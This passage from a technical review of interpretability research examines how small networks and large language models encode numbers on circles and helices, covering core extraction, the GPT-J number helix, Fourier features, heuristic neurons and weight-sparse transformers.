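*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* describes a mechanism modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 12 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4 is 5. Similarly, each circle in a network gives some answers higher scores than others, and only the correct answer scores well on every circle. The paper calls this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, because the frequencies needn't divide the modulus.

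The paper proves that a few random circles are usually enough. For modulus $n$, the correct answer leads every wrong one by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, if the number of circles $m$ satisfies

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

With $\rho=0.9$ and $\delta=0.1$, this gives five circles for modulus 59 and only nine for modulus 5,900. In experiments, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

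Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned number vectors were an exception. They used every available frequency, as the maximum-margin theorem in the previous section predicts for similar networks. Adding either learned vectors or another layer reduced the number of frequencies to a handful. The researchers don't know why.

A single circle, the smallest solution by number of circles, was rare and appeared only at extreme training settings. Narrow layers also had more neurons that mixed two frequencies, while wider layers came closer to one frequency per neuron. Individual neurons were therefore simpler in wider layers, though people who study small networks for clarity might expect the opposite.

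### Schiffman's three-dimensional cores

Schiffman looks for recurring mechanisms without specifying their form in advance. His method, Algorithmic Core Extraction, searches a layer for directions along which the activations vary and to which the outputs are sensitive. A direction that lacks either property does little for the task.

To find these directions, the method collects the mean-centered activations in a matrix $H$ and the outputs' sensitivities to them in a matrix $J$. A singular value decomposition of $HJ^T$ then ranks directions by the two properties jointly, and the top directions make up the "core". The core is sufficient if the network still performs the task when only the core remains, and necessary if removing it drops performance to about chance.

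Schiffman first trained three single-layer transformers on sequences made up of four different symbols. At each step, the current symbol repeated with probability 0.75 and otherwise was followed by the next one in a fixed cycle. Such a sequence is a Markov chain, meaning that the next symbol depends only on the current one. Always predicting a repeat gives the best possible accuracy, 75%, and all three networks reached 74.8%.

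The independently trained networks had almost unrelated weights, with cosine similarities near zero. But Schiffman found a three-dimensional core in each network's 64-dimensional hidden state. Keeping only the core left accuracy at 74.8%, and removing it reduced accuracy to 24–26%, about chance.

The cores lay at angles of 76 to 89 degrees to one another. This isn't surprising, because random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular. The overlap between cores was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and chance would give about 0.05. Different seeds use different axes, as in the earlier example with the matrix $M$.

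Schiffman then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of directions in two networks that vary together most closely. He reports average correlations near 0.99, though the values he lists average closer to 0.98. The first two of the three correlations are weak evidence, because even random subspaces scored 0.89 and 0.65. The third is stronger evidence, because in a larger set of 12 networks it was 0.95 for the cores, 0.16 for random subspaces and 0.45 for cores from untrained networks.

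Schiffman also fitted a linear rule that predicts the core's next state from its current one. The rule's eigenvalues, which describe how it rotates and shrinks its inputs, closely matched those of the Markov chain. He takes this as a sign that the networks represent the chain's dynamics, but any three-dimensional code that gives the four symbols separate points, not all in one plane, would produce the same eigenvalues, because the sequence follows the chain. The match therefore shows that the core tracks the current symbol, which any network must do to solve this task.

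The three dimensions are also nearly inevitable, since four points in general position span three dimensions. The experiment shows that unrelated weights can carry the same information, but the task allowed little variation in mechanism.

### A core that grows while the task stays the same

A network can solve modular addition in more ways. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53, and by epoch 800 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) all three had perfect accuracy on unseen sums. Sufficient and necessary cores appeared at about the same time. He fitted a rule for how the core changes when the answer increases by 1. The rule's eigenvalues moved onto the unit circle, so the rule rotates the core without shrinking it.

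All three networks had learned rotations, but with different frequencies. Each also used more than the one circle that the task strictly needs.

Schiffman then continued training the networks to 20,000 epochs. As the minimum-norm argument predicts, they kept adding circles while weight decay was on, and their cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50. Schiffman also switched off weight decay at epoch 900 in copies of the networks, and the cores of those copies stayed compact. The number of circles in a trained network therefore depends partly on how long it trained with weight decay.

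The number of dimensions sufficient for the task barely changed during this growth. What increased was the number Schiffman had to remove to bring accuracy down to chance. At epoch 2,000, the top ten directions were enough to do the task on average, and removing the top 18 brought accuracy close to chance. The choice of directions mattered: in random order, the two tests took 44 and 49. (The reported size of the core is the larger of these two thresholds and a third, based on the singular values. Sizes above 53 are partly an artefact of the method, because the singular value decomposition has at most 53 non-zero values.)

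A compact core and a redundant mechanism can both be real, because one test measures how few parts are sufficient and the other measures how many must be removed before the mechanism fails. Suppose a lift hangs from eight equal cables and needs two to stay up. Two cables are sufficient, but the lift falls only after someone cuts seven. If engineers add 18 more cables, two are still sufficient, but now 25 have to be cut. Someone who described the lift as hanging from two cables would be right that two could hold it, but would wrongly imply that those two carry the whole load and that the lift would fall if one of them broke.

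The ten-dimensional core is part of the trained network and can do the task without retraining, but in normal operation the other circles also contribute to the scores. Ten dimensions have room for five circles, so the core is still larger than the smallest possible solution.

### Cores in language models

Schiffman also applied the method to six language models from four families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. These runs are more independent than runs that differ only in seed, because their architectures and training data also differ.

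The first task was to choose between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "The key to the cabinets". In every model, the core was a single direction. Schiffman measured how often a plural prompt got a higher plural score than a singular one; chance would give 50%. Keeping only the core gave at least 91%, and reversing it gave less than 10%. After "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the core in one model lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised the probability of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

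With the core removed, accuracy was 10–24%, well below chance. The prompts may explain this, because the second noun always had the opposite number to the first. Without the core, the models probably made the verb agree with the nearer noun.

Prompts' positions along this direction correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families. Some correlation is inevitable because the direction separates singular from plural in every model, but the correlation stayed positive after Schiffman removed the effect of whether each noun was singular or plural.

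The second task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Schiffman needed two cores for this task, one at the repeated name and one at the end of the sentence. The smallest sufficient pairs had 6 to 51 combined dimensions, and pairs that were also necessary had 16 to 143. The gap is similar to the one in modular addition, although here it could also reflect a computation spread over several layers.

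A linear rule linking the two cores also transferred between models. Given a change in the first core, a rule from a different model predicted on average 60% of the second core's response, compared with 77% for the model's own rule. These results show that independently trained models share some directions that control their behaviour, but not that they compute the values along those directions in the same way.

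### Do larger networks contain the smallest one?

XOR is a simpler task for looking for a minimal solution inside a larger network. Its output is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two hidden neurons are enough to compute it, since one can detect whether at least one input is 1 and the other whether both are.

In a set of informal experiments, training rarely found this solution in a network with only two hidden neurons. Most runs got stuck with three of the four cases right. With a third hidden neuron, the first run succeeded. The experimenters then trained the larger network 20 times. In about 70% of the runs, they could delete one hidden neuron and the other two still computed XOR.

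At least one of the remaining networks had two hidden neurons that did the same job, each supplying half of the signal. Deleting one broke the network, but doubling the other's output weight repaired it. That network also had the minimal mechanism, but the deletion test missed it because one part was split across two neurons.

Extra neurons can therefore help training find a solution that would fit in a smaller network. The experimenters suggested that the third neuron gives training a way around obstacles, even if the finished network doesn't need it. But with only 20 runs, the true share could be anywhere from just under half to almost nine in ten. The experimenters also didn't rule out a bug in their code or try larger networks.

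### When training runs diverge

Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured differences between runs on a larger scale. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks: storing bits, comparing two values after a delay, generating sine waves and tracking a position from movements. They compared the networks' behaviour on sequences twice as long as the training sequences, how their hidden activations change over time, and their weights. The comparison of weights ignored differences in how the neurons were numbered.

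| Change | Differences in behaviour | Differences in activity over time | Differences in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Smaller | Smaller | Larger |
| More change to internal features during training | Larger | Smaller | Larger |
| Wider network | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

In the first row, as in Schiffman's Markov result, the networks have similar activity despite different weights. A harder task leaves fewer ways to succeed, but networks have to move further from their random starting weights to find them, so their final weights can be further apart. The second row shows that networks with similar activity on familiar inputs may still behave differently on new ones.

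The last two rows matter most for the study of small networks, because they show that two ways of making a network small have opposite effects on how much training runs differ. Narrow networks varied more between seeds, so a single one is a poor guide to what training usually finds. Penalties that favour fewer non-zero weights or fewer dimensions made the networks more alike. Huang and Rajan suggest that such penalties remove features the task doesn't need. But the penalty may have created the agreement, so it doesn't show that unpenalised networks use the same mechanism.

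### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that have identical outputs but very different internal representations. Each network draws one image by taking a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre as inputs and returning the pixel's colour values. The image therefore shows the network's output for every input, and each hidden neuron's activity can be drawn as an image too.

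One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A user saw 15 images and picked the most interesting as parents, and the program randomly changed the networks that generated them to produce the next set. The networks started small and gained neurons over the generations. Nobody set a target, but the process eventually produced an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then gave the same architecture new random weights and used gradient descent to make it reproduce the skull.

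In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. It had only 24 distinct hidden patterns. The trained network's hidden layers were a patchwork, with no clear symmetry until the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could make the skull open its mouth or wink, while the same kind of change in the trained network distorted the image.

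Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured" because it handles the two sides of the skull separately, and "entangled" because features that should be independent affect one another. They suspect that large language models have the same problem. In one of their examples, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got the same sum wrong every time for chickens, ducks and geese. This doesn't establish that GPT-3 had two adding mechanisms, because a single mechanism could have received the wrong numbers in the second case.

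Kumar and colleagues respond to several objections to the skull comparison:

- **The choice of axes.** The trained network might look orderly after a rotation. They tried other axes and changed the weights in random directions, and the difference remained.
- **The architecture.** Evolved networks use unusual activation functions, such as a bell curve that can produce symmetry in one step. Kumar and colleagues also trained ordinary ReLU networks and found the same disorder. They had to rearrange the evolved network into regular layers first, because gradient descent couldn't reproduce the skull in the original architecture.
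- **The choice of examples.** They picked weight changes that show each network at its best, but say that these are representative, and they published the full set.

Their replies don't remove the largest difference between the two networks, which is human selection. Picbreeder's users kept networks whose random changes produced interesting new images, and this favours networks in which small changes have orderly effects. Gradient descent trained its network to match one fixed image, with no reward for being easy to modify. The skull is also a rare success among a vast number of possible networks, and the paper examines only two other images in the same depth. Kumar and colleagues say they aren't claiming that Picbreeder's search is better or that gradient descent must always give a fractured result.

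The skull experiment compares two search methods, whereas Schiffman compared runs of the same method, so their results don't conflict. Kumar and colleagues show that an architecture can allow a tidy solution that training doesn't find. A useful next experiment would train a network on many related skulls, with different mouths and eyes. If the network still handled the two sides separately, training on a single fixed image would no longer be a good explanation for the separation.

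## Circles and helices in language models

Large language models have billions of parameters and learn to add as a by-product of predicting text, without anyone trying to make the adder small. If they also represent numbers as points on circles, then periodic encodings aren't just a result of fitting addition into a few dozen parameters. Several groups have found periodic encodings in language models, but they disagree about what the models do with them.

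### The number helix in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models trained on general text: GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. All three models read each number in this range as a single symbol, or token, so nothing in the input shows that 17 is a 1 followed by a 7.

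Most of their analysis concerns GPT-J. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running list of activations called the residual stream, which has 4,096 entries per token in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark recorded this list after the first layer for the numbers 0 to 359 and broke it down into waves. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. The activations also varied along one direction almost in proportion to the number, up to 99. They therefore modelled the residual stream for a number $a$ as

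$$\text{helix}(a)=C\,B(a)^T,$$

$$B(a)=\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right],$$

with periods $T=2, 5, 10$ and $100$. $B(a)$ contains nine quantities: the number itself and two coordinates on each of four circles. The matrix $C$ determines the direction and strength of each quantity in the residual stream. All four circles share a single line. With period 2, whole numbers can only land on two opposite points, so that "circle" is really a switch between even and odd.

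The evidence is stronger for some periods than for others. The numbers 0 to 99 pass through ten full cycles of period 10 but only one of period 100, so these data can't show that the period-100 circle repeats. Kantamneni and Tegmark included period 100 partly because its wave was large and partly because people write numbers in base ten. The wave with period 2 disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360, because an analysis of an odd number of points includes no wave with a period of exactly 2. They kept period 2 because it mattered in later tests.

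To find $C$, they first reduced the activations to 100 dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. They then used linear regression to find the coefficients that best predicted the reduced activations from the nine quantities, and reversed the first step to convert the result back to 4,096 activations for each number.

### Does GPT-J use the helix?

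A good fit shows that the activations contain the helix, but the model might not use it. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this with activation patching. If GPT-J is given 60 + 25, for example, they replace its activations for 60 with the fitted helix for 17 and measure how much the score for 42, the answer to 17 + 25, goes up. They averaged this over 100 pairs of prompts and compared the helix with four alternatives: the real activations for 17, the circles without the line, the first nine principal components, and a polynomial with terms from $a$ to $a^9$.

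The table shows the increase in the correct answer's score at whichever layer gave the largest effect.

| Task | Real activations | Helix | Circles only | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a\div5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a\times1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
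| Remainder of $a\div2$ | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix restores 7.21 of 8.34, or 86%. The principal components restore 73%, even though no other nine directions capture more of the variation, so the helix seems to capture the variation that matters for addition. The polynomial has as many terms but restores only 37%, so a smooth curve isn't enough.

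The circles alone restore 82%, so the line adds little, and the evidence for circles is stronger than the evidence for a helix. A number's size may still matter, because the circle with period 100 also indicates the size of any number below 100.

The helix does worse than the principal components on three of the six tasks: dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving $x-a=0$. It only ties with the polynomial on division. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model's number representations probably have further structure that the helix doesn't capture and some tasks require.

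Nine adjustable functions might fit almost anything, so the control experiments matter. When Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the resulting helix had no causal effect. When they fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%, it still outperformed the principal components. They also fitted a helix with period 100 to all the numbers except those ending in 3, and the missing numbers still fell roughly where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95. Removing the helix's dimensions from the residual stream harmed addition about as much as removing all the activations at that token. Together, these results are good evidence that GPT-J uses this encoding of its inputs when it adds.

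### From two numbers to their sum

GPT-J produces its answer at the equals sign, so information about both numbers has to reach that position. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, a small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the two helices there. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for $a+b$, and feed-forward layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers.

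The best evidence for the middle step comes from patching the activations at the equals sign. At some layers, a nine-term helix for $a+b$ worked better than 27 principal components. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that about 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough for it to answer 80% of the prompts it normally gets right. The inputs to these neurons rose and fell with $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, mostly at the same four periods. When they replaced the real inputs with fitted waves, the model performed about 75% as well.

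Kantamneni and Tegmark call this process the Clock, after the method attributed to small networks that do modular addition. But nobody has shown how the feed-forward layers turn the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a+b$. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the layers multiply sines and cosines, as in the formula for $\cos(a+b)$, but they couldn't isolate this step. A process like the Pizza could also put the answer on a helix, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found mostly Pizza-like neurons in a small network that others had labelled a Clock.

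In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Subhash Kantamneni writes that large models use roughly the same algorithm as a one-layer transformer, and that this gives hope that what we learn about small models will apply to large ones. The experiments support part of this claim by showing that small and large models encode their inputs and answers in similar ways. It is still unknown whether they do the same calculation in between.

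The results for Llama3.1-8B are weaker. The helix for each input number had a clear causal effect, but the helix for the sum fitted less well than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama may also use other methods, perhaps because its feed-forward layers have a different design.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied the same Llama model with questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could go halfway round. For the sum, it uses periods that suit base ten, such as 2, 5 and 10, and not 12. This makes it more likely that Llama does add with periodic codes. But it also shows that a model can have a circle that suits a task and still do the calculation elsewhere, so the shape of a representation isn't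 enough to establish the mechanism.

### Estimating the answer and finding its last digit

Before the helix study, Zhou, Fu and colleagues found waves in GPT-2-XL, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters (*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, 2024). They had first trained the model further on sums of numbers up to 260, and it then answered 99.74% of new sums correctly.

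The running example is 15 + 93 = 108. Some parts of the network raised the scores of all numbers close to 108, while others raised the scores of all even numbers or all numbers ending in 8. Waves with long periods provide the estimate, and waves with short periods provide the last digit. The estimate doesn't have to be precise, because if it narrows the answer down to between 104 and 112, knowing that the answer ends in 8 leaves only 108.

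Zhou and colleagues found that the feed-forward layers mainly made the estimate and the attention layers mainly handled remainders. Removing the slow waves from attention, or the fast waves from the feed-forward layers, did not change accuracy. But in GPT-J, attention mostly moved numbers around and the feed-forward layers did most of the calculation. The extra training on addition might explain the difference, or the two models may have learned to divide the work differently.

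### One circle for each digit?

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) argue that models store each digit on its own circle. They trained probes, simple functions that read a quantity from a network's activations, on 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others. The base-10 probes got every digit of a number right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for most other bases succeeded at most about 20% of the time, and probes for the whole number on a single circle succeeded less than 1% of the time.

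A circle for the tens digit isn't quite the same as a circle with period 100. The numbers 39 and 40 are 3.6 degrees apart on the period-100 circle, but 36 degrees apart on a circle that holds only the tens digit. A probe could still read the tens digit from either one. On the period-100 circle, it could rotate each number back by 4.5 steps and pick the nearest of ten evenly spaced points. The number 39 becomes 34.5, which rounds to 3 tens, and 40 becomes 35.5, which rounds to 4 tens. This method gives the correct tens digit for every number, but with a margin of only 1.8 degrees at the boundaries.

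Levy and Geva also edited numbers inside Llama 3 8B by moving a digit to the opposite side of its circle. This should add 5 to the digit modulo 10, so changing the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The output was exactly as intended in only 10–15% of cases, depending on the digit, and close in about half. A similar edit based on a straight line worked less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore have some effect, but the model probably also stores numbers in another form, or has already copied some of the information elsewhere by the time of the edit. This experiment doesn't separate the two accounts either, because half a turn of the period-100 circle adds 50, which also changes the tens digit by 5.

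The models' mistakes fit both accounts too. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its errors affected a single digit, often not the last one. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's study, 45.7% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. Two numbers that differ by 10 have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so their positions differ only on the line and the largest circle. Carrying doesn't seem to be the problem, because answers that were 10 too low were no more likely than other errors to come from sums that needed a carry.

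### Waves or a bag of rules?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe the mechanism as a "bag of heuristics", with no single method of adding. They studied Llama 3 in two sizes, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, some of which the helix study also used. In their main example, 226 − 68, one neuron is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond when a number is even or falls in a certain range. Each raises the correct answer's score a little, and together they raise it enough for that answer to score highest.

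In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems. In Pythia, switching off 25 relevant neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they tested, so rules of this kind didn't replace an earlier method.

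Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as only part of a more complex mechanism. But a wave and a rule can describe the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's input for a sum $s$ is $\cos(2\pi(s-8)/10)$, and the neuron is active only when this exceeds 0.9. Sums ending in 8 give 1, while those ending in 7 or 9 give 0.81. The neuron therefore implements the rule "the answer ends in 8" using the sum's position on a circle. Similarly, a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be responding to one peak of a slow wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted neurons' inputs, while Nikankin and colleagues classified their activity, so both accounts could be right.

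The two accounts do conflict over whether the model forms a single representation of the sum before choosing an answer. In the helix account, later neurons all read the same helix for $a+b$, whereas in the heuristics account they respond to separate patterns in the problem and needn't share a representation of the sum. The patching results at the equals sign favour a shared representation in GPT-J. Nikankin and colleagues did most of their analysis on a Llama 3 model, and the helix for the sum fitted less well in Llama, so the models may differ.

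Researchers could test this by replacing the helix for 42 with the helix for 57 halfway through GPT-J and recording the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues classified. If the neurons for even answers switched off and those for answers ending in 7 switched on, they would depend on a shared representation of the sum. If many of the neurons did not change, the bag of rules would be the better description.

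Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people defined the types of rule in their study in advance, which may have influenced what they found. Kantamneni and Tegmark likewise chose the formula for the helix before fitting it, which may have influenced their findings too.

### Why periods of 2, 5 and 10?

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with these periods in every language model they examined, including some that aren't transformers, and in word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector. The same waves appear in counts of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. A wave in a model's number vectors could therefore reflect only word frequencies.

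Fu and colleagues distinguish between a wave being present and being useful. They count a period as useful if a linear probe can read a number's remainder after division by that period, such as the last digit for period 10. They prove that the probe needs a wave with that period, or with that period divided by a whole number, but that even a strong wave doesn't guarantee success.

Points on a line show how this can happen. Each number sits at position $r+Bm$, where $r$ is its last digit and $m$ is the rest of the number, so 25 has $r=5$ and $m=2$. If $B$ is close to zero, all the numbers ending in 7 sit near position 7, and a probe can find them. If $B=1$, then 7, 16 and 25 all land on position 7, and no probe could recover their last digits. Numbers ending in 7 are still one step further along, on average, than those ending in 6, so the wave with period 10 is as strong as when $B$ is close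 to zero.

This happens in real networks. Fu and colleagues trained several types of network with about 300 million parameters on the same text. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had a stronger wave with period 10 than a transformer did, but probes couldn't read the last digit from it better than chance. They could once the LSTM was given connections that carry activations past each layer.

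They then altered the transformer's training text. The table shows how well a probe could read the last digit, from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect).

| Change to the training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| No more than eight numbers in each passage | 77.2 |
| No more than one number in each passage | 45.0 |
| Passages cut into pairs of tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between passages | 28.8 |
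| Every number redrawn at random, keeping overall frequencies | About 0 |

The waves had nearly the same strength in every row. How often a number appears is enough to produce them, but a usable code for the last digit also depends on the words and other numbers around that number. In existing models trained on ordinary text, from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, probes could recover a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly. The code therefore recurs across models much more widely than most mechanisms found in small networks.

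Training on addition can also produce a usable encoding of numbers, but only under some conditions. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, which the network read in groups of three, it learned their remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. Each three-digit group in the answer wraps round at 1,000, so the network has to do modular addition. With sums below 1,000, which never wrap round, the encoding varied with the random seed and the training algorithm, and probes for these remainders stayed near chance.

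This helps to explain an earlier result of Zhou and colleagues. Their model learned the fast waves if it started from general language training. If it learned to add from random weights, it didn't learn them and was less accurate, but an untrained model given the number vectors from a trained one reached perfect accuracy. The numbers in these experiments were single tokens, and their sums didn't wrap round. So addition pushes a network towards a periodic code only when the sums wrap round, as they do in any adder that writes its answer digit by digit.

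The periods also depend on the number system. Fu and colleagues found that networks trained to add in base 15 learned remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the waves had no consistent periods and the probes failed. Their explanation is that a network can split the task into smaller ones when the base is a product of two different primes, as 10 and 15 are, but not when it is a power of 2, like 16.

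### How text can bend a line into a loop

Models also arrange months in a circle, even though months have no base-ten notation. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this to how often words appear together. They observe that how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They prove that, given this symmetry, the vectors in a word-embedding model must follow sine and cosine waves.

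A simplified example with the four seasons shows why. Suppose each pair of season names has a score that is positive if the two words appear together more often than they would by chance, and negative if they appear together less often.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Summer | −0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 1 |

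A word-embedding model learns the strongest patterns in such a table, which are its leading eigenvectors. Here the two strongest are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), each with an eigenvalue of 1.6. The other two eigenvalues are 0.4. If the model keeps two dimensions, it places winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), apart from a common scale factor. The seasons form a circle, although the model was not given a calendar or trained to calculate with one.

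Karkada and colleagues found that the months still formed a circle after they removed all the data on months appearing together. Other words supplied the missing information, because "ski" tends to appear near "December" and "beach" near "August". The researchers also found close matches to their predicted shapes in large language models, though their proofs apply only to word embeddings.

For a sequence that doesn't wrap round, such as years or numbers, the theory predicts an open, rippled curve made up of waves that get steadily weaker as their frequency rises. This could account for a slow bend in a model's number line, but not for the spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. Those spikes require something else that makes numbers with the same last digit alike, such as the surrounding words in Fu and colleagues' experiments.

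### Fitting many values into little space

Statistics of text can explain how a circle arises, but a circle may also help the model calculate. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J could add by using positions along a straight line. They fitted a line to its number representations, and it fit closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.997. Yet for sums below 100, adding the positions and picking the nearest number gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right over 80% of the time.

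The poor result isn't surprising. For numbers from 0 to 99, leaving 0.3% of the variance unexplained means a typical error of about 1.6 per number, and the sum has to be within 0.5 to round correctly. Levy and Geva similarly argue that a 1% error turns 120 into 121 if the number is represented on a line, but is too small to change any digit if each digit has its own circle.

Circles let a network keep many values apart without using large activations. Suppose it has to represent the numbers 0 to 99 with vectors no longer than 1. On a line from −1 to 1, neighbours are 0.02 apart. With one circle of period 10 and another of period 100, each with a radius of 0.71, the closest two numbers are 0.44 apart, about 22 times as far. The circles take four dimensions instead of one, but the code tolerates far more noise. In this respect, the code is the opposite of the running sum in Litzenberger's adder.

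The same advantage could apply to quantities unrelated to base ten. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The model must track how many characters are on the line, though it receives tokens of different lengths. Gurnee and colleagues found that it represents the count on a curve in a few dimensions, and that each feature along the curve responds to part of the range, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to particular locations. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports features with similar hill-shaped responses in openly available models.

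*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) models the character count as a helix that makes one turn every 155 characters. The fit used counts from 20 to 150, which cover about 84% of a turn. The fitted curve is closer to an open loop than to a repeating code, and it resembles the curves that Karkada and colleagues predict for sequences with two ends. Methods of analysis can also create slow waves themselves. Zarechnev's 69-degree digit arc is a much shorter bent line. "Helix" can therefore mean a slightly curled line as well as a code that repeats many times.

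The vectors GPT-2 learns for positions in its input also lie close to a helix. One proposed reason is that a helix makes it easy to look back a fixed number of tokens, because the same rotation and shift work from any starting position. A straight line would allow this too, but GPT-2 rescales its activations to a standard size before each attention layer, which would reduce a line through the origin to only two distinct points. A curled-up line can fit many well-separated positions into a small space. This explanation is plausible but seems to be untested. GPT-2 learned this helix in training, whereas Zarechnev fixed the one in his adder.

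### Helices in small recurrent adders

An informal study looked for helices in small recurrent networks trained to add three-digit numbers in bases 3 to 10, reading the lowest digits first. Each network had four hidden units per digit value, so the base-10 network had 40 units and about 2,400 weights. The networks were far smaller than GPT-J, but no one had tried to make them as small as possible. They also added six-digit numbers almost perfectly.

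In base 10, a helix with one turn over the ten digits accounted for 88% of the variation in the vectors the network learned for its input digits. For most bases, the digits fitted a helix better in their natural order than in random order. The vectors used to produce the answer also fitted a helix well.

The smallest bases provide little evidence because the helix has three adjustable components, so in base 3 it can fit any three vectors perfectly, in any order. Base 10 is a better test, but a high overall fit could come mostly from the line, mostly from the circle, or from both. Nobody patched the fitted helix into these networks either, so it isn't clear that they add with it. That experiment would be easy to run, and because the networks are so small, it might also show how the helices of two numbers become the helix of their sum, which is still unexplained in GPT-J.

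## Pruned, sparse and otherwise compressed versions of larger models

Addition is hard to trace inside GPT-J partly because so many neurons could contribute. Researchers can try to extract something small from a large network instead of building a small network separately and hoping that it resembles the large one. They do this in three ways, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

| Approach | What happens to the large network | What would make the small object informative |
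|---|---|---|
| Train a sparse network from the start | Nothing, because the sparse network is separate | A change inside one network predicts the effect of the matching change in the other |
| Shrink a trained network | It loses parts, and the remaining weights may change | The remaining parts do the same jobs as before, including on new inputs |
| Write a shorter description | Nothing, because its weights stay the same | Each part of the description matches a step in the network, and removing that step has the predicted effect |

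In all three cases, matching outputs alone isn't enough.

### Training with almost every weight at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which as few as one weight in a thousand is non-zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They were motivated by one hypothesis about superposition, that an ordinary "dense" network, with nearly all its weights non-zero, approximates a much larger network with few connections. If so, training a wide network with few connections might produce the larger network directly.

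The transformers learned to predict Python code. After every training step, the program kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. The share it kept fell gradually over the first half of training. The program also kept only about a quarter of the activations at various points in the network.

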